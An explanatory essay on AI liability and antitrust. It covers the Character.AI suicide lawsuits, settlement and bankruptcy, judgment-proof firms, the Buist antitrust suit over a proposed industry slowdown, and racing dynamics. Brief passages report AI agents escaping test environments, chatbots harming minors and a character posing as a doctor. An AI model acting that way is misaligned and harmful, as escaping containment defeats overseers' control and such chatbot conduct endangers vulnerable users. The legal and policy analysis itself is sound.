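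The company replied that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, a passage quoted in a critical commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank. She let Garcia bring product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over what its characters expressed. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app.

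The ruling gave the families bargaining power but settled few legal questions. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and one trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. Garcia would still have had to prove that the chatbot caused the death of a boy who was already having mental health problems.

No jury considered that question. On 7 January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and four other families in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The families avoided a trial they might have lost, but the settlement meant that no appeals court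 would decide in their cases whether a chatbot is a product.

### Changes to the app, and Kentucky's suit

The lawsuits changed the app. Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two suits. In late 2025, about 21 months after Sewell Setzer's death, it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This restriction was a much larger concession than a warning label because the company was giving up part of its audience.

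Kentucky sued the day after the settlement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the suit the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) objected that the new limit covered only users who reported being under 18. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that had allegedly posed as a licensed doctor. Ryan's *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* reports that New York investigators recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15.

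Other states negotiated with the company over safety terms but could not reach agreement before it went bankrupt. In October a large group of attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limit on minors "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Any safety terms in the private settlements are secret, so only a court order or a public agreement with the states would reliably preserve the changes the lawsuits brought about.

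### Why the company ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent.

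The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy. Between January and August the company spent about $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, while revenue reached only $5.3 million in August, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment*. Those two costs averaged about $9.5 million a month, so even at August's revenue and without legal bills, the company would have lost about $4 million a month.

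The lawsuits did more damage when the company tried to sell itself. Its banker approached 28 possible buyers before the bankruptcy filing, and they liked the product but were put off by the lawsuits and investigations, according to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*. The lawsuits probably prevented a sale that might otherwise have rescued a loss-making start-up with millions of users.

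An earlier deal had already put a large sum out of creditors' reach. In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders and many of its researchers. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) put the licence fee at $2 billion and said it would help buy out early investors, while PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) put the deal at $2.7 billion. Sewell Setzer had died six months before the deal, and his mother sued about two months after it.

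Creditors can sometimes recover payments that left a company unable to meet its debts. Federal bankruptcy law covers only payments made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing, which narrowly excludes one made in August 2024, but many state laws allow four years. The creditors would generally have to show that the company got too little in return and that the deal left it insolvent or short of capital. That would be hard to prove because investors had recently valued the business at $1 billion.

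Antitrust law may have made the families' position worse. OODA Loop reports that Google and Character.AI considered an acquisition and concluded that regulators would probably block it. If Google had bought the company, it would have owned the business facing these claims and could easily have paid them. The licensing deal instead gave Google the technology and the founders and left the claims with a weakened start-up.

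### What bankruptcy does to an injury claim

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company and most attempts to collect from it, with an exception for governments enforcing safety and consumer laws. A state can usually keep seeking an injunction, but it cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky may therefore still force changes to the app, while a family seeking damages has to file a claim and wait.

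Secured lenders are paid first from the value of the particular property that backs their loans, as a bank is from a mortgaged house. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' fees, come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Injured people usually come after all of these, as unsecured creditors who share what remains in proportion to what the company owes them. In a liquidation, punitive damages and government penalties rank lower still.

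Suppose a bankrupt company raises $45 million, owes a secured lender $10 million and spends another $10 million on the bankruptcy case. That leaves $25 million for unsecured creditors. If they are owed $75 million in total, each receives a third of their claim, so a family with a $3 million settlement gets $1 million.

A buyer can also acquire the assets free of old claims. A federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the buyer of the bankrupt Trans World Airlines did not take on employees' discrimination claims against the airline. That court's rulings bind the Delaware judge handling Character.AI's case. A buyer remains liable for its own conduct after the sale, so the sale order would not protect a new owner that let the same chatbot harm another child. But a family whose child died in 2024 would have no claim against that owner.

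### The auction and the families' share

The company announced two sales on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, formed less than three weeks earlier, won the app and the business with a bid worth more than $32 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that $24.7 million of this is cash and that a venture fund called Octave backs the buyer. Disney is to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026) reports that the states and a watchdog assessing the sale's effect on users' privacy asked the judge to delay the 7 December approval hearing by a week.

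The winning bid is about 3 per cent of the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023. The two sales bring in $44.7 million in cash. The company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, as Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports, so the sales alone would cover between 45 and 89 per cent of them before the costs of the case. Any other cash the company holds would raise that figure, and injury claims would lower it if the estimate undervalued them.

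Neither the company nor the families have said what the families will receive. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that in October the five settlements were not yet final or paid. It is unclear whether the company has any secured lenders, or how much of the settlement money was to come from Google. Google's share matters most because Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically protect Google from the families' claims.

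Much of the company's remaining value went to its employees. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney hired 66 of the 86 and expects to pay them $180 million over three years. That is nine times what it will pay for the licence, and none of it goes to creditors. The states complain that the hiring deterred other bidders. *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms* (Zigterman, 2026) reports that an official committee of unsecured creditors has subpoenaed Character.AI's former chief executive, who is now Disney's chief technology officer. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the legal releases that Disney and the former employees negotiated, though he can consider them later.

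Protecting users and paying victims can also conflict. The states want the court to exclude the most sensitive chats, including those about self-harm, from the sale, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The company has promised not to transfer accounts of users under 18, but the states think it probably classified many children as adults. Stricter conditions would protect those children but might lower the sale price, leaving less money for the families whose children were harmed.

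### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell's "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) analyses what happens when an injurer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. A firm worth $50 million whose product could cause $500 million of harm can lose at most $50 million. If the chance of an accident is one in a hundred, the expected harm is $5 million, but the firm's expected loss is only $500,000. A $2 million safeguard that removed the risk would therefore be worth buying for society, but the firm would refuse it.

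Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose another safeguard costs $400,000 and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the firm only $250,000 in expected losses, so the firm does not buy it. Under negligence, buying it would count as reasonable care and free the firm from liability, which removes the whole $500,000 expected loss, so the firm buys it. This is a reason to hesitate to impose strict liability on small AI companies, provided that courts can tell what reasonable care is.

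Character.AI only partly fits the model. In 2023 a billion-dollar company would have had reason to worry about several wrongful-death verdicts. But Garcia's case took 15 months to reach a settlement that was still unpaid nine months later, and a start-up may not last that long. If its founders think there is a 70 per cent chance that it will be broke by the time a court rules, the threat of a judgment deters them less than a third as much as it should, however much the company is worth today.

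### Companies worth hundreds of billions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could pay damages for harms like those in the Character.AI cases. If 1,000 families each won $10 million, the $10 billion total would hurt any of these companies but probably bankrupt none of them. The states bringing larger suits against OpenAI also assume that it can pay.

A company can survive far larger bills if its ordinary business keeps earning. BP spent about $65 billion on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and kept selling oil. But Pacific Gas and Electric, a large California utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. It settled with the victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares.

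A frontier developer might be less able than BP to pay for a disaster, because its market value is an estimate of future profits, and a disaster caused by its model could destroy much of that value just as the victims needed it. Google would still have its advertising business, but OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from the models that a government might order them to switch off. Their researchers are not assets a court can sell, and they could leave for a rival, as Character.AI's did. The deterrent effect of liability therefore depends on the company's value after the accident, which could be much less than its value when it took the risk.

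In a catastrophe, Shavell's example would apply directly to a company with $500 billion to lose. The US Department of Transportation values each life at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so 400,000 deaths would be a loss of over $5 trillion, and the company would take less than a tenth of that into account. Shavell later studied two remedies, requiring firms to hold minimum assets or to buy insurance. Either could have helped the Character.AI families, but neither is enough for harms larger than any company or insurer could cover.

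## The antitrust suit over the proposal to slow AI development

Antitrust law can hinder precautions as well as punish companies for neglecting them. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly. A joint slowdown is one of the few precautions that would take effect before a catastrophe, so the case, Buist v. Anthropic, matters for safety and not only for subscription prices.

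### From the essay to the lawsuit

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes one promise from two requests in Amodei's essay of 12 September. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which it could do alone. The two requests, for common limits and negotiations with China, would bind its competitors too. Amodei acknowledged that agreeing on limits would be legally difficult, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and said that officials would not need to take part in them.

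Amodei's rivals responded the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly. Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules, but added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin. The subscribers filed their complaint six days later in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

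The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among the main rivals that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers because subscribers get less for their money. They say the coordination began in July, when the leading companies signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and mostly took place on 12 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

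The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They object to a private plan that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if such agreements control its safety. A person can consistently want a slowdown and distrust the people organising it, but these plaintiffs claim to be injured because their chatbots will improve too slowly, which is an odd complaint from people who accept that development needs to slow down for safety.

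The injury is also hard to measure. To award damages, a court would have to estimate how good Claude would have been without the alleged agreement and what the difference was worth to a monthly subscriber. An injunction is a more realistic aim, because the Clayton Act, which supplements the Sherman Act, lets private parties seek one against "threatened loss or damage".

No judge is known to have ruled on whether the complaint states a valid claim. The dispute so far has concerned SpaceXAI's attempt to split off from the case and send its part to arbitration, a private process in which customers usually have to bring claims one at a time. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to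 separate the company. Defeating a procedural motion is weak evidence that a claim will succeed, though. In another suit, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Microsoft failed to move that case to arbitration but persuaded the judge to dismiss the antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

### Whether the companies agreed to anything

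Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably. A company that slows down on its own does not break Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

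Nobody has produced a contract among the AI companies. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint rests on their leaders' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. In principle, public statements can be enough to prove a conspiracy. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), the manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas, and named all eight as recipients on each letter. The distributors made substantially the changes he wanted. No one proved that they had discussed the plan with each other, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the others had received the invitation and that the plan would work only if they all joined. Similarly,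 if an online essay invites AI companies to slow down, each company knows that its rivals have read the invitation.

Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) is the companies' best precedent. Consumers alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, and relied mainly on the fact that all of them had stayed out. They also quoted a chief executive who had told a newspaper that competing in another company's territory might turn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. It said that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour doesn't suggest one when each company had its own reason for it. The Court also noted that, in the same interview, the executive had called the business unsustainable.

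The AI plaintiffs have stronger evidence than parallel behaviour, because the defendants' leaders endorsed the same proposal on the same day. But the proposal was that companies should be allowed to coordinate in future. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he thought no agreement existed yet and that none lawfully could. Altman's reply is more awkward for the defence. A suspicious reader could take it to mean that OpenAI would start coordinating immediately, though he may only have meant that OpenAI would improve its own safety work.

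The July statement also weakens the companies' defense. To infer an agreement, judges look for conduct that would be irrational for a company acting alone, and the signatories had said that competition makes it costly to slow down alone. If one of them later slowed, a plaintiff could argue that it must have expected the others to do the same. OpenAI can answer that it paused training in late September after its agents escaped again, which gave it reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

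The same federal court recently let a comparable case proceed. Consumers accuse Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting the supply of a type of memory chip. The chipmakers quoted Judge Posner's remark that competitors in concentrated markets "watch each other like hawks". On 14 November Judge Noël Wise replied that the allegations were closer to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026). Those consumers could cite simultaneous production cuts and a 171.8 per cent rise in prices over a year. The AI subscribers sued within a week and had no similar evidence, and in August Ferguson had described new models as arriving almost weekly. The public endorsements might be enough for their complaint to survive a motion to dismiss, but to win they will probably need private messages showing that somebody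 made a commitment.

### Automatic illegality or a weighing of effects

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the judge has to choose a standard for judging it. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal per se, meaning automatically, regardless of the competitors' reasons. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes, and individuals can face up to ten years in prison.

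Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their effects on competition. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that they could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement. These cases are long and expensive, and defendants usually win them.

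An agreement among AI companies to slow development looks like a restriction of output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that companies contracting to pause development would run a considerable risk of automatic condemnation. But he notes that judges sometimes decline to apply the automatic rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, or in an industry that could not exist without cooperation. The Supreme Court gave the second reason in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), a case about televised college football, because teams cannot play unless they agree on rules. AI companies could use the first reason more easily, since no American court is known to have judged an agreement to pause AI research. They can hardly claim that their product needs such an agreement, since they have sold models for years without one.

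David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, makes a more ambitious argument. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that agreements to prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that serves a larger legitimate deal. For example, the seller of a bakery can promise the buyer not to open another one next door, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the business.

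It is difficult to identify a larger deal to which the pause would be ancillary. Eleven states and the District of Columbia have told the federal agencies that a restraint counts as ancillary only if it is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. A pause that is the whole point of an agreement would not be subordinate, but a pause while companies jointly repair a flaw they found in a joint test might be. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about writing safety protocols together and let slower releases follow as a side effect.

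### Whether safety is a defence

The companies would presumably want to argue that a slower pace might save lives. The Supreme Court considered that type of argument in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics prevented competitive bidding by forbidding members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and careless work, and that people would die in badly designed structures.

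The Court refused to hear evidence on whether this was true. It said that under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself is unreasonable, because Congress has already settled that question. Making an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

A lawyer for Anthropic might try to distinguish National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) by arguing that AI accidents hurt strangers, whom competition for customers cannot protect. But a collapsing bridge also kills strangers, and the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' safety defense. The scale of harm also differs, since a badly built bridge does not threaten everyone. A judge could consider this a very good reason for Congress to act and still have no authority to weigh it. In NCAA v. Alston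 (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court again told defendants who wanted immunity for the sake of other social goals to ask Congress for it.

The Court left the companies some room when it said in the engineers' case that professional rules can sometimes promote competition. Defendants have since presented safety as a benefit to the market. An AI company would argue that customers buy more from an industry they trust, and that one bad disaster could close the market for everybody. This is a reasonable argument for common tests, because a bank that can compare the results of different models is a better-informed buyer. The argument is much weaker for a pause, because a judge would have to accept that the companies are increasing competition over the long run by agreeing not to compete now, and most cartels could claim something similar.

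### The carmakers' smog case

Antitrust enforcers have also challenged an agreement that made products more dangerous. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment for controlling exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents on this equipment without royalties. According to the government, they had also agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others, which removed any reason to hurry. It alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After California approved devices made by independent companies, the carmakers were able to fit their own for the 1966 model year.

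The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, and accepted a court order that barred them from restraining each other's work on pollution controls. The case never went to trial, so it produced no ruling on the law. It is still the best historical evidence that joint safety research can lead companies to delay safety improvements together.

In 2021, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former senior official in the antitrust division, thinks AI companies could face similar accusations of manipulating quality if they agreed not to deploy safety measures, according to Clubic.

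The AI leaders proposed the opposite, to restrain what their models can do so that safety work can catch up. But the smog case still bears on how they would have to draft an agreement. If four companies agree to run the same ten tests before each release, none of them gains much by inventing an eleventh. The agreement would have to leave each company free to be more careful than the rest and to advertise that it is. The Justice Department would have had much less to object to if the carmakers had agreed on a minimum level of pollution control and then competed to exceed it.

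An enforcer can also misuse the smog precedent. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted, and the Justice Department investigated them for possible antitrust violations. It dropped the investigation in early 2020 without bringing a case. AI companies that made a safety pact against a president's wishes would have to expect a similar investigation.

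### Asking the government for a slowdown

The plaintiffs in Buist had a legal reason to say they did not object to the companies' lobbying. In Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), railway companies trying to hurt competing lorry firms had run a publicity campaign against them and helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing lorries to carry heavier loads. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, because people have a right to petition their government and officials need to hear from them, whatever their motives.

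Antitrust law lets the AI companies meet, draft a bill that would halve the pace of their own research, and lobby for it together, even if the bill would ruin smaller rivals. Once a law requires them to pause, they can obey it without antitrust risk. But they would not be protected if they agreed to start slowing down while Congress considers the bill.

Official encouragement also does not amount to permission. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because the officials had not approved the scheme in the way Congress required. The companies that signed the White House Accord would have the same problem if they treated the president's signature as permission to coordinate their releases.

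### Kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

Sharing information about incidents carries the least legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that companies were unlikely to have antitrust trouble for exchanging technical information about threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies distinguished this information from prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. A report on how a group of agents escaped a test environment resembles a warning about a computer virus. A report that also revealed how capable a competitor's next model was, or when it would go on sale, would be closer to the prohibited kind.

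Shared safety tests also carry relatively little antitrust risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own evaluations on each other's models, but only on those already released. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept them from testing unreleased models, when a warning would be more useful. Judges generally apply the rule of reason to bodies that set technical standards, but they intervene when members rig the standard. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with recruits who voted down a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, although governments routinely copied the association's code into law.

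The antitrust risk rises when companies agree on conditions for releasing a model. Companies can each publish their results on a common hacking test and decide for themselves what to do, which informs customers without restricting anyone. But if they all promise to withhold any model that scores above a certain level, they have agreed to limit what they sell. aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, notes that a company helping to choose this level also influences when its competitors' models reach the market.

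The participants would be in the worst legal position if they enforced the conditions on outsiders. In Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had arbitrarily refused to approve its heater, and that member utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who used one. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Cloud companies that jointly refused computing power to developers without an approved safety certificate would be doing much the same thing. Most of the large cloud companies also own stakes in frontier developers.

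An agreed pause carries the most antitrust risk of all, though much depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead takes four versions from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett on coordinated pausing. In the first, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and its rivals stop under public pressure alone. This raises little concern because no company has promised anything. In the second, the companies sign a contract to pause whenever any of them fails a test, which risks automatic condemnation. In the third, each company signs a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to stop when one fails. The effect on output is the same as under the contract, but an independent auditor applying fixed tests would give the companies a respectable argument that the rule of reason should apply. In the fourth, a statute requires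 the pause, and antitrust law no longer applies.

The auditor's independence would then become a legal issue as well as a practical one. The American Conservative complains that METR, which Amodei named as a model evaluator, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even so, a rival that METR ordered to stop work would certainly raise the connection in court.

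A private pause would also be fragile, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. If one company secretly kept training, the others could not sue it for breaking the agreement. Cheating would also be hard to spot, whereas price-fixers can check each other's prices. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, exactly like one answering questions about recipes.

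### Letters, guidance and exemptions

The government's quickest way to reduce these risks is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, has said that any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". A letter does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

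General guidance has the same limit but would help more companies. The two agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them as outdated, over Ferguson's dissent. They began work on a replacement in February 2026. aicentral wrote in July that public comments had closed in May and no new guidelines had followed. Restoring the old guidelines would do little for a pause, because their safe zone for joint research normally required at least three independent research efforts besides the joint one, and a pact among all the frontier developers would leave none.

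Only Congress can protect companies from antitrust suits by every possible plaintiff. It gave partial protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Joint research that qualifies is judged under the rule of reason, and companies that register it pay single instead of triple damages if they lose. But the statute excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would amend it to permit temporary restrictions that are tied to a demonstrated risk and subject to review. He also points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in which Congress exempted exchanges of information about cyber threats from antitrust law altogether.

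Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a closer precedent for a pause. It has allowed the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors in the interest of national defence, monitored by the attorney general and the FTC. The government used it in 2020 so that companies making and distributing medical supplies could coordinate during the pandemic. Section 708 is stricter than Amodei's proposal, in which officials would grant permission but would not have to attend the companies' discussions.

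Few people in Washington support a waiver. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the big companies want to keep smaller ones out. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such an exemption to the most powerful companies in history. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share the worry. The eleven states and the District of Columbia object in general to exceptions for particular industries. According to Mondaq, current and former federal antitrust officials are generally sceptical of an exemption, though the Justice Department is reportedly considering updated guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and think that companies can hold safety talks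 without an exemption.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He is largely right about incident reports and common tests, but his argument does not cover an agreed pause, which the law probably does prohibit. The two sides are often discussing different proposals, partly because the companies have made different requests. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators in October about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

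If the purpose is a slowdown, the case for an exemption is weaker than it looks, because Congress would have to pass a statute either way and could use it to set the limits itself. Unlike an exemption, a direct rule would cover companies that refuse to cooperate, and Amodei himself calls regulation the most effective way to slow down. The advantage of an exemption is that legislators would not need to know where the limits should be, and the companies could change them in a week. But the companies would then be deciding how fast to go, which is what Hawley objects to.

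### Whether antitrust could make AI safer

Khan would rather use antitrust law against the AI companies' ties to each other and to their suppliers. She attached an FTC staff report to her September reminder about existing law. The report, published in January 2025 in her last days as chair, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers, a portion of their revenue, and some consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on using their partners' computers. The staff warned that this could make it hard for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them.

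The report was about competition, but Khan thinks such arrangements also affect safety. Common Dreams reports her view that the "highly concentrated and interconnected structure of these markets" undermines accountability. Her example is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The cloud partnerships could have a similar effect. A cloud company is one of the few outsiders that could cut off a careless developer overnight. But Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to aicentral. Either company would lose a great deal of money by cutting off the developer it has invested in.

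Breaking up the AI companies would be much harder under existing law. Being large isn't illegal. A court can order a break-up to undo an unlawful merger or to remedy a monopoly obtained or kept by unlawful means, but judges have become reluctant to do so. In 2001 an appeals court reversed an order to split Microsoft, and in 2025 the judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist in online search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. No frontier developer has an obvious monopoly. In August, Ferguson called competition among them "pretty ferocious" and said he was more worried about chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A general break-up would probably need a new statute, which Khan seems to accept.

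If Congress passed a law that increased competition among AI developers, many people who worry about catastrophic harm would expect it to make things worse, because more rivals would mean a faster race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalised this fear in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's care.

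If the teams know each other's abilities, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leading team's level of care can be no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, its level of care is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If it took more care, the second-place team could overtake it by taking less. Adding teams shrinks the typical lead. When abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from about 67 to 83 per cent.

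The model's figures are not forecasts, and the fear depends on its assumptions that there is a single winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that no court or regulator punishes carelessness along the way. The result also depends on how hostile the teams are. If each team thinks a rival's victory is only half as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.3 supports a care level of 0.6, which helps Amodei's case for cooperation. Companies also have a reason to be selective about what they share, because in the model the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities. Reports of escaped agents seem worth exchanging, but progress reports on the next AI model might make the race worse.

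A break-up would also weaken liability. If a developer were split into four companies, each worth a quarter as much, all four could copy the same model, but each would have less to lose in a lawsuit and less money to compensate victims. Google's advertising business could pay the damages from a large AI accident, but an independent Google DeepMind might not be able to.

Competition did help in the smog case, because independent companies offered devices that the carmakers were holding back, and California required people to buy them. AI customers will pay for a model that does not delete their files or leak their data, so rivalry probably makes models safer for the people who use them. But those customers have little reason to pay for protecting a stranger's servers. Forcing the cloud companies to sell their stakes in developers would address Khan's concern about accountability without creating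 another frontier developer, so the objection about racing applies least to this part of her programme. Even so, it might increase the developers' need for revenue and lead them to release models before they are ready.

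## A proposal to charge companies for harms no one could compensate

Splitting an AI company into four would leave each part with less money to compensate victims, but even the undivided company could not pay for human extinction. At a round $10 million per life, a little below the Department of Transportation's figure, the lives of all eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion (80,000 trillion dollars). Releasing a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would therefore have an expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) of $80 billion.

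A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction costs it at most $1 million in expectation. No court would impose even that loss, since after extinction nobody could sue or collect. In the AXRP interview, Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants to strengthen tort law, compares a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion. The company expects to gain $50 billion and lose $1 million. Society as a whole comes out ahead only if the model's benefits to other people are worth more than $30 billion.

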